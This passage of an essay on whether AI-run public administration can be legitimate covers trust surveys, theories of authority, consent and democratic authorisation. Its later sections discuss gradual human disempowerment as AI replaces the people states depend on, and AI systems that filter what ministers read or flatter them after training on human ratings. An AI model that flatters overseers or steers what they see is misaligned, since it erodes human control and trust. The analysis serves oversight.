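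The most common response, from 35% of people overall and more than 40% in Britain, was to be confident about none of the six. This seems to conflict with Wuttke and colleagues' finding that 45.4% of British participants wanted more AI, but those participants had just read about late payments and tired clerks, whereas the OECD asked about AI in general. Around a quarter of answers in the OECD survey were neutral or "do not know", so many people may not yet have a settled opinion.

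People who trust their government tend to be more optimistic about its use of AI, but countries with high trust are not consistently more optimistic than others. In Norway, Iceland and Estonia, over 40% of people were confident about none of the six outcomes, even though Estonia is famous for its online public services. A government with a good reputation therefore can't assume that people will trust its use of AI. Among individuals, trust in the state may lead to confidence in its AI rather than the reverse, in which case making the AI popular would do little to increase trust in the state.

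Confidence that the government would regulate new technologies appropriately predicted optimism about government AI far better than anything else in the survey. Both questions are about whether the government can handle technology well, which makes this result less informative.

Better services could still build trust. OECD's *Day-to-day interactions with public institutions and their implications for trust* (2026) treats ordinary dealings with public services as a source of trust, alongside major policy decisions. In the 2025 survey, satisfaction with administrative services was associated with 5.4 percentage points higher trust in the civil service and 4.1 points higher trust in local government, with weaker links to trust in other institutions. If AI improves a benefits office, much of the credit may therefore go to the civil service and relatively little to the ministers who bought the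 system.

People also judge AI in benefits administration differently from AI in government generally. In another OECD survey, from 2024, 40% thought using AI to help process applications for social programmes was good for users, 25% thought it was not, and 30% were uncertain. Only 44% were confident that governments would limit AI in claims assessment to cases where it was safe and trustworthy.

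### Trust after the Dutch and Australian scandals

Real failures offer a better test than imagined ones, and the Dutch childcare benefits affair has the best data. Every year, the Dutch benefits agency, Dienst Toeslagen, surveys people who receive its payments. The figures below come from its reports *Belevingsonderzoek toeslaggerechtigden en maatschappelijke intermediairs* (2024) and *Belevingsonderzoek toeslaggerechtigden en maatschappelijke intermediairs 2025* (2025). The last column shows how recipients rated the acceptability of breaking the rules on purpose, for example by trying to get more money than they were entitled to, on a scale from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 5.

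| Year | Average rating of the agency (1 to 10) | Share rating it 5 or lower | Acceptability of deliberate rule-breaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 6.10 | 31% | 1.68 |
| 2019 | 6.64 | 17% | 1.81 |
| 2021 | 6.03 | 31% | 1.86 |
| 2022 | 6.27 | 26% | 1.97 |
| 2023 | 6.05 | 29% | 1.53 |
| 2025 | 6.93 | 16% | 1.56 |

The agency's rating rose between 2015 and 2019, while it was wrongly treating thousands of parents as fraudsters. The rating fell only as the facts came out, and by 2021, the year the government resigned over the affair, almost a third of recipients gave the agency a failing mark. Most recipients had no reason to know what was happening to other families. The survey also covers rent and healthcare benefits, and parents who had lost all their payments would no longer have been surveyed. An assessor relying on these ratings in 2019 would have concluded that the agency was improving.

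The recovery is also hard to interpret because most of it came between 2023 and 2024, when the agency changed its name in the question from "Belastingdienst-Toeslagen" to "Dienst Toeslagen". The old name included the tax authority, which the public associated with the scandal. The new name could have contributed to the recovery, but services may also have improved, since satisfaction with the telephone line rose over the same period.

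Ratings of the tax authority followed a similar course. According to the Belastingdienst's *Fiscale Monitor 2025* (2025), private taxpayers' average rating fell from 6.60 in 2019 to 5.92 in 2023 and then rose to 6.44 in 2025. Most taxpayers had never claimed childcare benefit, so the scandal may have damaged the authority's reputation even among people it did not affect.

The pandemic happened in the same years as the Dutch childcare affair. *Longitudinale studie naar het afgenomen vertrouwen gedurende de coronapandemie*, by Snel, Engbersen and colleagues, describes how Dutch trust in government rose when the virus arrived and then fell. It mentions the childcare affair as one of several possible reasons for the fall, along with immigration, the consequences of gas extraction in Groningen and the government's handling of the pandemic. Comparing trust before and after the affair cannot separate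 their effects. It also cannot show how much of the anger was about the use of a computer, because politicians and officials did much of the damage themselves.

There is even less evidence for Australia. *Trust steadies but people still do not feel heard* (OECD, 2026) includes Australia among its 33 countries, but the survey began in 2021, after Robodebt had ended. The Australian Election Study, which polls voters after each federal election, goes back further. The share who thought people in government could be trusted fell from 43% in 2007 to 26% in 2016, mostly before Robodebt began and before the public knew much about it. It was 25% in 2019 and 30% in 2022. Robodebt may have kept trust low or slowed its recovery, but national figures would probably not show even a serious loss of trust among the roughly 433,000 people who received unlawful demands.

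### Trust, duty and compliance

A question about "the government" can mean the ministers now in office or the whole system. The difference matters because voters can replace ministers they distrust, and a state that allows this may be more legitimate as a result. More surprisingly, people can evidently lose faith in the political class and still vote for the incumbents. In the Netherlands, Prime Minister Mark Rutte's party, the VVD, came first in the election held two months after his government resigned. When pollsters asked voters about the childcare affair that month for I&O Research's *Vertrouwen in overheid na drie grote kwesties* (2021), one VVD supporter blamed the whole of politics for it but backed the government's pandemic policy.

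Approval of AI is another attitude, and the one researchers have measured most often. It can fall without harming the state if people believe the government will listen and use less AI. It can also be high among people who despise politicians and would rather have a machine decide.

Neither attitude shows whether people feel bound by a decision they dislike. Scharpf expects people who share a belief in the state's legitimacy to feel bound in this way, but few studies of AI have measured this directly. The Dutch surveys come closer than most, with questions for benefit recipients such as whether citizenship brings an obligation to be honest about benefits. The recipients' combined score for "benefit morale" averaged 4.22 out of 5 in 2023, while trust in the agency was 3.06.

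Trust and benefit morale were only moderately correlated (0.36), with differences in trust accounting for about 13% of the differences in morale. Between 2022 and 2023, recipients' ratings of the agency fell, but they also found deliberate rule-breaking less acceptable. The agency had switched to a survey panel with more highly educated members, which may explain part of that change. In 2025, taxpayers rated the Belastingdienst higher but trusted it less, while their belief that they ought to pay tax stayed about the same.

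This is fairly reassuring for a state that automates. People may think they owe honesty to other taxpayers, or to their own conscience, whatever they think of the agency. But the statements are easy to agree with, since hardly anyone will tell a benefits agency that lying to it is fine. Being honest on a form is also a different duty from accepting a refusal.

Researchers have hardly measured whether people comply less when AI makes the state's decisions, and surveys are a poor substitute. The American workers put less effort into their jobs under an algorithm even though their stated opinions on government AI did not change. Claimants might likewise become less cooperative without changing their survey answers.

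A benefits agency could use its own records to test whether people comply as readily with AI decisions as with those made by officials. Suppose it has to send 20,000 people letters asking them to repay £500. Officials decide a random half of the cases and AI decides the rest, under the same rules and with the same right of appeal, and each letter states who made the decision. If 70% of people repay within a month after a decision by an official and 67% after one by AI, the AI group has 300 more unpaid debts. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 1.3 percentage points with groups this large. The agency would also have to check that the demands were equally accurate in both groups, because people have good reason not to pay money they don't owe.

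Repayment is not evidence of legitimacy if the agency deducts the money from later benefits. Better software could even raise compliance while people's sense of duty weakened, because the agency would catch more people who break the rules. The most informative duties are therefore those the agency can barely enforce, such as reporting that a partner has moved in. Random audits before and after automation could estimate how many people had failed to report a partner, provided the agency had not become better at detecting them in the meantime.

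## Whether legitimacy could rest on something other than rules

If a state can no longer show that its decisions follow the rules, it may give people a different reason to accept those decisions. Ministers could tell a man whose claim was refused that the agency now pays most claims within a day, that its AI system judges claims better than he can, that he agreed to the system's use when he applied, or that the public chose the standards the system follows.

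Much ordinary automation needs no new justification. Stone and Mittelstadt assume that a power the state has already legitimised stays legitimate, and they look for a new ground only where automation changes the power or who holds it. One of their examples is COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely defendants are to reoffend. It gave its maker, Northpointe, influence over detention that only the state had held before. The supplier of the benefits agency's model would be in a similar position if its software determined what counts as living as a couple. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argues that nothing new needs legitimising, because governments put AI into systems that already coerce people. Stone and Mittelstadt reply that a new party or a new power creates a new relationship even if the amount of coercion stays the same.

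### Good results

Some people accept a state because its services work. Political scientists call this performance legitimacy, which is close to Scharpf's concept of output legitimacy.

An AI-run agency could do well on this ground. Its system approves 810,000 of the 900,000 claims it settles alone, and if it pays them within a day instead of after six weeks, most claimants will be pleased. But they would probably have accepted the decisions anyway, since they got what they wanted. The state needs legitimacy most with the 90,000 people it refused, and paying other people quickly gives the man no obvious reason to accept his refusal. He might accept it if he expects the system to serve him well over his lifetime, as people stay with an insurer that has turned down one claim, but that reason gets weaker each time the agency refuses him.

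Support based on results also tends to fall when results get worse. The political scientist David Easton distinguished specific support, which depends on what a government delivers, from diffuse support, which is goodwill that outlasts disappointments. Good services mainly produce specific support. A government can lose it without making a mistake, because a recession may triple the number of claims, or people may get so used to being paid within a day that waiting a week feels like a failure.

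Competitive elections partly protect a state's legitimacy when government performs badly. Samuel Huntington argued in *The Third Wave* (1991) that a democracy's legitimacy rests on its procedures, and that disappointed voters can remove the people in office and keep the system. Where voters cannot remove the rulers, bad results count against the whole regime, so its leaders have more reason to justify their rule by delivering growth and services. The difference is one of degree, since such regimes also appeal to religion, tradition or nationalism. The leaders of the United Arab Emirates, whom voters do not choose, have promised that their AI programme will make government more accurate, but that promise is weak evidence of why people there obey.

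Heavy automation probably raises both the rewards and the risks of basing legitimacy on results. One fault could stop payments across the country overnight, and ministers who had defended the system only by its speed would then have no other argument for it.

A government whose legitimacy rests on results has to keep producing them and let someone independent measure them. The measures should include wrongful refusals as well as waiting times, because averages can improve while a minority suffers badly. This happened at the Dutch benefits agency, whose ratings improved before the childcare scandal broke. An assessor could use regional service outages to see how much support depends on service. If trust collapses where payments stop for a week and returns when they resume, people were supporting the service more than the state's right to run it.

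Even excellent results don't explain why this agency, and not some other efficient organisation, is entitled to decide. Stone and Mittelstadt point out that preventing murder was a good reason to enforce the murder laws of apartheid South Africa, although the regime was clearly illegitimate. Good results can likewise justify going along with a particular decision, and they help a lawful state keep its support.

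### Superior judgement

A government could make the bolder claim that people should follow the AI system because it knows better than they do what they ought to do. The best-developed theory of this type is Joseph Raz's service conception, so named because it holds that an authority earns its standing by serving the people under it. Raz first gave an account of it decades before revising it in *The Problem of Authority* (2006).

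Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, sets out Raz's two main conditions for legitimate authority. The first, the normal justification thesis, is that people act better on reasons they already have by following the authority's directives than by working out for themselves what those reasons require. In Placani's example, a yacht club's board bans inflatable slides from the marina. A member may have no opinion about slides, but she wants the club to run well, and the board can judge better than she can what that takes. The second, the independence condition, is that acting on the right reasons in the matter at hand is more important than deciding for oneself.

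Cyr (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Government Decisions and Legitimate Authority*, applies Raz's test to government AI and distinguishes two kinds of authority that accuracy might provide. A theoretical authority, such as a weather forecaster, gives people reasons to believe something, while a practical authority gives them reasons to act. A very accurate AI system could plainly be a theoretical authority, but a government that sends someone a refusal letter is claiming practical authority.

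The man already has reasons that bear on his claim. He ought to take what the law gives him and no more, and he benefits from a fair scheme that he may need again. People are poor judges in their own cases, so he might act on those reasons better by accepting the agency's answer. Suppose claimants judge their own entitlement correctly 70% of the time, caseworkers 90% and the AI system 95%. Both do better than the claimants, so either could pass Raz's first condition. The system's extra five points are a good reason to prefer it, but they don't create an authority that the caseworkers lacked.

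By the same figures, this authority would be patchy. If the system were right about only 60% of self-employed claimants, they would do better to trust their own judgment, and it would have no authority over them on this ground, however accurate it was on average. Viehoff notes in *Democratic Equality and Political Authority* that most theorists think no state has authority over all its subjects on every issue it legislates about. He calls these exceptions "authority gaps" and suggests that a law's democratic origin may fill some of them.

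The independence condition would matter more as agencies gave AI systems more ambitious tasks. Whether a claimant's income is under the limit isn't something he has good reason to decide for himself. But a system might also predict that he would earn most as an electrician and order him to train as one. Even if the prediction was right, he may have good reason to choose his own occupation, and perhaps to choose wrongly.

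Raz also requires that people be able to form reliable beliefs about whether an authority is legitimate, and Placani thinks this requirement causes trouble for the theory. People may follow an authority because they hope to do better, without believing that it is legitimate. They may have no common scale for weighing a better decision against making the decision themselves. And what the right reasons require may be too vague for anyone to tell whether following the authority helps. This last problem is severe for the couple rule, because its right answer may never be known.

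For Raz, a legitimate directive replaces the reasons that the authority was supposed to weigh, much as a court's verdict ends the argument between the parties. *Against Deference to Authority* argues that the service conception doesn't support so much deference, because people would probably do better to obey out of habit unless something is clearly wrong. That seems a better fit for an AI system that is right 95% of the time, and it would have the man comply for now and appeal.

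### Being right and being in charge

Raz discusses critics who accept much of this but think political authority also needs a special bond between rulers and ruled, such as consent or membership of the same community. David Estlund objects more directly in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*. He grants that some political decisions are better than others and that some people know better than others which decisions those are, but he denies that this knowledge gives them any right to rule. "You might be correct," he writes, "but what makes you boss?" He calls the inference from expertise to authority the expert/boss fallacy.

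In an earlier essay, Estlund wrote that if some people know what society ought to do, there is a strong reason to think they should have the power to do it. But this argument needs a principle connecting the knowledge to the power. Estlund's own principle is that expertise can justify authority only if the claim to expertise is acceptable to reasonable citizens, though not necessarily to everyone.

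The economist Bryan Caplan challenged Estlund on this in an exchange about whether economists should have more say than other voters. In Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006), he replied that "because I know best", if true, is a much better answer than "because there are more of us". He also suspected that Estlund had defined acceptability in a way that made democracy win. Caplan is right that a majority needs a justification too, and being numerous isn't much of one. But his answer works only if the experts do know best, and Estlund argues in Cato Unbound (2006) that reasonable citizens could doubt the experts even if they were right. With AI, the evidence of superior judgement would often come from the company selling the system or the government using it, which gives people fairly good grounds for doubt.

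Peter, in *Political Authority and Expertise*, takes a position between Raz and Estlund. She argues that expertise can be a basis for legitimate authority, but that political decisions often concern complex questions on which nobody has robust enough expertise, and that in those cases people need to be accountable to one another. Rondel (2012), in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, argues against Raz that the soundness of outcomes cannot fully explain why democratic decisions bind people.

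Estlund objects that being wiser than others does not entitle anyone to rule them. This objection does not apply to most routine AI decisions, because caseworkers never claimed authority on the basis of wisdom. Their authority came from the law that gave them their jobs, and decisions by software applying the same law can rest on that authority. The objection does apply when ministers defend a refusal by saying that the system is usually right, whatever the law says about the applicant's case.

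To base its legitimacy on superior judgement, the state would therefore have to publish independent tests for each kind of claimant and decision, stay out of choices that people should make for themselves, and still answer Estlund's objection. Superior judgement looks usable as a supplementary basis where right answers exist and auditors can check them, as with tax arithmetic. It is weakest where rules are vague, which is where a government would most like to rely on it.

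### Danaher's threat of algocracy

Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), applies Estlund's worry to computers. He uses "algocracy" to mean a system of government in which algorithms structure and limit how people take part in decisions. Officials may create one by adopting algorithms for good reasons, such as speed and accuracy, and end up with a government whose decisions nobody can understand.

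He argues that legitimate procedures must allow people to participate in them and understand them. Growing reliance on algorithms reduces the opportunities for both, and so, he concludes, threatens legitimacy. This threat is separate from concerns about privacy, since a system could handle personal data properly and still be incomprehensible.

Danaher illustrates it with Amazon warehouses, where an algorithm puts each item wherever there is shelf space. Unrelated products end up side by side, and workers depend on the algorithm to find anything. They understand that it is meant to save space and time, but not how it works. He argues that people need to understand more than this when a state coerces them. Taxpayers, for example, must be able to examine and dispute the factors a program uses to pick out likely tax evaders, though not every line of its code.

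He doesn't recommend getting rid of the algorithms. He thinks legitimacy depends on both results and procedure, and algorithms can improve both. They can help an understaffed tax office find evaders, for example, and the legal scholar Tal Zarsky argues that they can protect minorities from officials' prejudices. So Danaher looks for ways to keep people involved:

- Human review works only if reviewers can understand the system, and the few who can may become a new ruling elite of experts.
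- Drugs or implants that improve people's thinking might help citizens keep up with the experts, but probably not with the algorithms.
- Citizens could record what officials do, but recordings don't explain how a program reached its result.
- People could have AI assistants of their own to interpret the government's systems.

The last idea sounded futuristic in 2016, but claimants now use chatbots to write appeals. Danaher expected people to end up deferring to their assistants without understanding much more. He pointed to chess, where the best teams of people and computers at the time were those whose human members didn't second-guess the machine. That danger is real, but an assistant can still help a claimant who doesn't fully understand it by finding an error that a tribunal can confirm.

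Chomanski (2022) replies that Danaher's comparison is unfair to machines. He imagines a queen who judges criminal cases and is harsher when she is hungry or her polo team has lost. The queen starts taking advice from a sage who never explains herself, and independent auditors find that the verdicts become more accurate. The auditors then find that the sage would be even more accurate on her own, so the queen defers to her. Chomanski thinks we should welcome each step, even though the reasons for the verdicts get harder to see. Real judges aren't very transparent either. In one study he cites, judges setting bail said they had considered defendants' ties to the community, but in practice they followed the prosecutor's recommendation.

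The story depends on auditors who can tell who is guilty, but nobody can do that convincingly for a rule like the couple rule. The queen also remains on the throne, so people can blame her if the sage turns out to be corrupt.

Chomanski raises a problem for algocracy too. He imagines a city that holds a public consultation open to everyone but reachable only by helicopter. An algorithm that citizens could understand only after expensive training is open in much the same sense. Poor people, who are often the targets of these systems, can least afford the training. But he concludes that voters may lose little under algocracy, since they already know little about how governments decide, and that the choice should probably depend on results.

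That last step seems hasty. Voters who pay no attention still benefit when other people can investigate the state, as Dutch parents benefited when lawyers and journalists exposed the childcare affair. Incomprehensible software could take away that protection even if the average voter knew as little as before.

Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, replies that opaque government loses legitimacy only because it leads to breaches of the public's rights and of rulers' obligations to the public. Algorithmic decision-makers don't seem to have such obligations in the relevant sense, so he thinks critics of algorithmic rule need a new argument. This may be true of a state ruled by an algorithm alone, but in an agency that uses one, the minister and officials still have their obligations, including the duty to give reasons, which opaque software can make them breach.

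### Consent and public reason

Consent would avoid the expert/boss problem, because people who freely agree to an arrangement have given someone a right over them. The agency might add a box to its form that says, "I agree that an AI system may decide my claim." Stone and Mittelstadt explain why ticking it would rarely count as consent. Consent has to be informed, and people often don't know that a system exists, what data its developers used or how it is likely to affect them. Better notices could fix some of this, but probably not when specialists struggle to explain the model.

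Consent also has to be voluntary, which requires a reasonable alternative. A state agency is usually the only provider, and where there are others, they may all use AI or be too far away. Stone and Mittelstadt add that poor and marginalised people have the fewest alternatives, so a state that relied on consent would be least legitimate towards the people it affects most. They think consent could work for minor matters that people can reasonably do without.

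The state could make consent more genuine by offering claimants an equally good decision from an official, but the choice is less free if the official takes much longer. Suppose 60% of claimants choose AI when both routes take a week, and 98% do when an official takes eight months. Then about 38% of claimants agreed to AI because they couldn't wait, and the agency should not count them as willing. Giving everyone a real alternative would also use up much of the saving from automation, so consent can at most supplement the law for a few low-stakes services.

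People can easily mistake long use of a system for consent to it. Stone and Mittelstadt call people's reluctance to re-examine familiar institutions "embeddedness", and warn that it can lead them to overlook unethical behaviour. Automated systems also gain acceptance because computers and large datasets look objective and commercial secrecy makes the systems hard to check. After twenty years of AI decisions, many claimants would never have known anything else. An assessor could give a random half of claimants a plain account of the system, including its errors and who controls it, then ask all of them whether they accept its decisions. If acceptance is far lower in the informed half, much of the other half's acceptance is habit.

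Public reason bases legitimacy on reasons that people could be expected to accept, rather than on their actual agreement. The idea comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who assumed that reasonable people will always disagree about religion, morality and much of politics. On his view, political power is legitimate if it follows a constitution whose essentials no reasonable person would reject. Supporters must defend those essentials with widely shared beliefs and uncontroversial science rather than, say, scripture. Reuben Binns has suggested extending this to algorithms, so that an organisation would have to justify its system to the people affected in terms they share.

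Stone and Mittelstadt object that shared reasons may establish that citizens have equal rights, but don't settle the much finer questions a system's designers have to answer. Suppose the agency's model scores 100,000 pairs of people and treats those above 0.5 as couples. That wrongly refuses 3,000 single people and wrongly pays 2,000 couples. Raising the threshold to 0.7 cuts the wrong refusals to 1,000 but increases the wrong payments to 6,000. The lower threshold makes fewer mistakes overall, while the higher one protects more people who have nothing else to live on. Reasonable people who agree that citizens have equal rights could choose either.

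Public reason can still rule out features of a system that officials could defend only by appealing to beliefs many reasonable citizens reject. For example, an agency could not defend scoring people by religion to those who practise a different one. Stone and Mittelstadt allow that public reason may do more where a system has become part of society's basic structure, a possibility raised by the philosopher Iason Gabriel. The systems in a state run mostly by AI would be strong candidates. Shared reasons might then establish that every claimant must have an appeal, but they would still not fix the threshold. Somebody would still have to make the remaining choices, and would need the right to make them.

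### Democratic authorisation

Stone and Mittelstadt are most hopeful about giving that right to democratic institutions. On this view, power is troubling because some people hold it over others, and democracy reduces that inequality by giving everyone equal influence over common decisions. Voters needn't design the software. Parliaments let insurance companies set premiums without voting on each one, because the law determines who may sell insurance and within what limits. Parliaments could authorise AI systems in the same way and leave the technical work to specialists.

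Democratic legitimacy requires more than an election every few years. Stone and Mittelstadt, drawing on Niko Kolodny, say that people should choose their representatives, influence the policies those representatives follow and be able to contest the results. Influence is never fully equal where wealth and education differ, so they treat democratic legitimacy as a matter of degree. They also warn that democratic approval doesn't guarantee justice. Benefit claimants are a minority in most countries, and a majority could knowingly approve a system that treats claimants harshly.

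*Public Constitutional AI* (Abiri, 2024) offers a detailed proposal for involving the public. It starts from Anthropic's constitution for Claude and the associated training method, in which developers reward a model for answers that fit the written principles. Anthropic published a new version in January 2026 that relies more on explaining its reasons, but the company still decides what goes into it.

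Abiri thinks two deficits keep AI from having legitimate authority. The opacity deficit arises because people cannot follow a system's general assumptions or its reasons in a particular case. The political community deficit arises because a model works by statistical inference and takes no part in the shared life and arguments of the people it affects. A private constitution written by a company reduces the opacity deficit somewhat, because people can read and criticise the principles. It does little about the political community deficit, since the company is asking the public to trust it with political choices.

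Abiri proposes that the public write the constitution, through hearings, citizens' assemblies and online consultations. Developers of all the most advanced models used by a country's government or businesses would be required, or given strong incentives, to train them on it. AI courts would then build up case law, giving developers concrete examples of what the principles mean. Abiri presents the plan as a thought experiment. It assumes that AI will greatly change who holds power in society and that training on principles works as its developers say.

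The plan would better answer the question of who chose a model's values. It would help the refused man less with his own case, because he could read the principles and still not know why the model thought he was part of a couple. A small country that rents its models might also struggle to make a foreign supplier retrain them.

### What a vote on principles can authorise

Suppose a citizens' assembly drafts the principle that the state should treat two people as a couple only if they really share their lives, and voters approve it. The benefits agency's model then applies it to 100,000 claims a year. The vote may not have authorised all those decisions.

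Parliaments have always approved laws in general terms and left others to interpret them. People accept a tribunal's authority to rule on cases that voters never discussed. But parliament's approval covers the process of interpretation as well as the words of the law. People can watch and change that process because tribunals publish their interpretations, higher courts correct them, and parliament can amend the law in response.

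Two equally accurate versions of a model can disagree about thousands of claims, even though both might seem faithful to the principle that voters approved. Voters cannot have chosen between the versions by approving the principle, and a supplier's update may make that choice for them.

The public could narrow the gap by authorising examples along with principles. The agency could give a citizens' panel 400 files, chosen at random from the 100,000, and compare its majority verdicts with the model's. If they agreed on 360, the model would probably be departing from the panel's view in 7,000 to 13,000 claims a year. The disagreements would be more useful than the total, because if many involved former partners who still shared a flat, parliament could pass a rule about such cases. The agency would need to repeat the exercise with new files whenever the model changed, because a supplier could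 train a model to do well on the old ones.

*Beyond transparency* supports something similar. It argues that explanations aimed at individuals can leave them dependent on AI experts and officials, and recommends justifying whole systems by standards set through politics. People could then see how a system distributes benefits and burdens, and whom to hold responsible. The man would still need to know why the agency refused him, but a public justification would help his representatives find out whether it had wronged others like him.

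An assessor could check whether authorisation has failed by finding out who or what last changed the meaning of a rule. Voting still has some influence if parliament, a court or an accountable official made the change and it is on record, but it has become a formality if the change came from a software update that nobody examined. It would also suggest failure if the model made the same decisions after a public consultation as before, whatever people had said.

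Democratic authorisation mostly repairs rational-legal authority. People would still obey standards that a recognised body had enacted, and they could still complain that a decision broke those standards. The authority would be of a different kind if parliament approved the system itself and declared its decisions correct by definition. A claimant could then no longer argue that the agency had misapplied the law, because the law would be whatever the model's current version produced. Voters could authorise such a system, but their authorisation would mean little unless they could also withdraw it.

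## Whether people can still take decisions back from AI

Voters can withdraw their approval of an AI-run benefits agency only if the government has a reason to listen to them and the agency can decide claims without the AI. The second condition is reversibility, which means that a state can return decisions from AI to people within a tolerable time and at a tolerable cost. A government could lose both its reason to listen and its ability to take decisions back without abolishing an election or breaking a law.

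In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a slow loss of human influence over institutions as AI replaces the people those institutions depended on. They discuss the economy and culture as well as the state, and think the process could plausibly end in human extinction. Much of their argument about states holds up even if extinction seems far-fetched.

### Why states have needed their citizens

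People influence a state in two ways, according to Kulveit and colleagues. They vote, protest and answer consultations, and they also matter because the state needs them to pay taxes, staff offices, serve in the army and obey most laws without constant policing. Even a dictator needs prison guards and has to worry about a coup.

This need has given rulers a reason to treat people tolerably well. Kulveit and colleagues, following the sociologist Charles Tilly, suggest that states paid for schools and extended political rights partly because they needed educated workers and motivated soldiers. They think this dependence may protect people more than elections do, although it is easy to overlook because no state has ever been without it.

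AI could reduce each of these needs. If AI systems did most of the work in an economy, the government could tax the profits and would lose little revenue when its citizens were poor or badly educated. If machines did most of the work of soldiers and police, fewer people could refuse an order to fire on a crowd. Software in government offices would carry out instructions that a clerk might have questioned. A state that could easily detect most breaches of its rules would also depend less on willing compliance.

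Elected officials can lose control of decisions to AI without anyone planning it. Governments adopt AI because rival states do, because it is faster and cheaper, and because it does not take bribes or build its own power base. The early results may well be good, with less crime and better services. Elections go on as before, but the politicians who win them decide less and less. They increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what existing law means, and the boards that supervise these systems need more AI to understand them.

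Some remedies could make the problem worse. If the state taxed AI companies and paid an income to everyone who had lost a job, it would prevent poverty. But most of the population would then depend on the benefits agency, and the government would no longer need their taxes.

The weakest step in the argument is the inference that a state that needs people less will serve them less. Governments already look after many people they don't need, such as pensioners and severely disabled people, who pay little tax and do no military service. Votes and moral beliefs evidently have some influence. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that the state does need these people's working relatives, who expect to grow old too. It is hard to know which explanation matters more, because no country has yet had a population its government could do without.

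### The comparison with oil-funded states

The nearest thing to a precedent is the rentier state, which relies on outside income such as oil revenue. Kulveit and colleagues take the idea from a 1987 work by Beblawi and Luciani. A government with oil money can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army, and it can leave its citizens largely untaxed, so they engage less in politics. A state that relies on AI profits might behave the same way.

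They don't test the comparison, and it is weak in several places. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that a windfall does less damage where institutions are already strong. Some oil-rich autocracies were autocracies before the oil, so the money may have preserved their governments' power without creating it. Oil is also unusually easy for a government to control because it comes out of the ground in a few places, whereas AI profits go to companies that can move abroad or are already based there. A small state that rents its AI from a foreign supplier might get no windfall at all.

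The comparison with oil states may understate the danger of AI in another respect. Oil money replaced taxes, but oil states still needed clerks, police officers and soldiers, and many employed a large share of their citizens. AI could replace the staff as well as the taxes, which has no precedent among oil states.

The United Arab Emirates will be a poor test case because its government had oil wealth and unelected leaders long before it announced its AI programme. If residents have little say over its AI agents in 2030, those earlier conditions may be the reason.

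### What automating the civil service would change by itself

A state that automates decisions on benefits, taxes and permits still taxes workers' wages and needs people to staff its police and army. Most of what Kulveit and colleagues worry about would not yet have happened in such a state.

Such a state employs far fewer people who see how the government treats individuals and might object. The benefits agency, for example, used to need about 94 clerks for its small claims. Suppose a minister orders the agency to refuse valid claims, and each person who has to carry out the order has an independent 1% chance of going to the press. With 94 clerks, there is a 61% chance that at least one does. If five engineers can make the change in the software, the chance is 5%.

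That calculation overstates how much clerks protect citizens, because their warnings can be ignored. Government lawyers warned about Robodebt and case managers warned about the Dutch childcare policy, but in both cases the harm went on for years. Officials can also use their discretion against citizens, as Dutch officials did when they singled out Ghanaian applicants. And an AI agent's log might preserve better evidence of an unlawful order than a clerk's memory, provided that someone outside the government can read it.

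Automated offices could make the later steps easier, though, because records that software can search across every agency would be useful to an automated police force. An assessor should therefore find out separately who staffs the offices, who staffs the police and army, and where the revenue comes from. A country that has automated only its offices is still far from the situation Kulveit and colleagues describe, but it would be close if it also policed its streets with machines and relied on AI profits for revenue, even if it still held elections.

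### When withdrawn consent restrains a government

The open withdrawal of consent, which Beetham calls delegitimation, restrains a government only if someone in power notices it, people can act together, and the government loses something when they refuse to cooperate.

Automation makes all of these less certain. A clerk could hardly miss an angry crowd at the counter, but ten thousand angry messages to a chatbot may go unread. Claimants who once met in a waiting room now get their refusals on their phones and may not know that anyone else has the same problem. Organising could become easier in one respect, because a faulty system wrongs thousands of people in the same way, which gives them a common cause once a lawyer finds the fault.

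The bigger difficulty for claimants is that refusing to repay would cost the agency little. If 20,000 of them each refused to repay £500, the agency would be short of £10 million, or 0.8% of what it pays out in a year, and it could deduct the money from their later benefits. Taxpayers have more leverage, as did the agency's clerks, who could have gone on strike.

In a democracy, people can still vote after the government automates its offices, so it also risks losing their votes. But claimants are usually a minority, and a candidate who promises that humans will decide their claims can only deliver if the agency is still able to do it.

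High public acceptance can therefore make decisions harder to take back from AI, because a government has little reason to keep trained officials or pay for a fallback when most people are happy with the system. Wuttke and colleagues expect people to begin feeling a loss of control only after AI has spread, and by then the officials may have gone. Low acceptance may not stop the system either, because a government that needs little from claimants, or that cannot switch the system off, could leave it running through years of protest. An assessor who finds that 80% of the public approves should still ask what would happen if approval fell to 30%.

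Beliefs about a state's legitimacy have probably restrained rulers most through the people who carry out their orders. A tax inspector who thinks a demand is illegitimate can delay it, question it or resign. When software replaces her, she can still disagree and vote, but the government no longer needs her cooperation.

### The Chancellor Trap

Elected politicians can also lose power while keeping all their formal authority. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) uses the history of imperial China to explain how. Emperors made the final decisions but could not read everything. After the first Ming emperor abolished the office of prime minister in 1380, secretaries began to attach a proposed reply to each document. Only the emperor could approve the reply, and he usually did. Under the earlier Tang dynasty, the eunuchs who carried urgent military messages came to control which reports the emperor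 saw first. If he read about a famine only after approving a military campaign, the news came too late to affect that decision.

AI systems can both choose what a politician reads and draft what she signs. Suppose the minister responsible for benefits asks why refusals have risen. A search system picks the ten most relevant of 4,000 documents, none of them a complaint from former partners who still share a flat. A language model summarises the ten and offers three options, all about faster processing. Nobody has lied to the minister, and she is free to choose any of the three.

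Niu adds that developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, so a model may learn to tell users what they want to hear. A historical parallel is the Qin dynasty chancellor who brought a deer to court, called it a horse, and later prosecuted the officials who had said it was a deer. The parallel is loose because the officials were afraid of the chancellor, and fear isn't why a model would flatter a minister.

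Ministers have always depended on civil servants for information and drafts, as Weber complained, and civil servants have interests of their own. The new risk is that one AI system could brief every ministry, leaving no rival department to offer a different version of events. Niu proposes that such a system list the documents it found but left out, with a reason for each. Officials would also have to pause and inspect the evidence before approving a high-stakes draft, and each draft would come with a written case against it. These steps take time, and Niu accepts the delay in order to keep people in charge.

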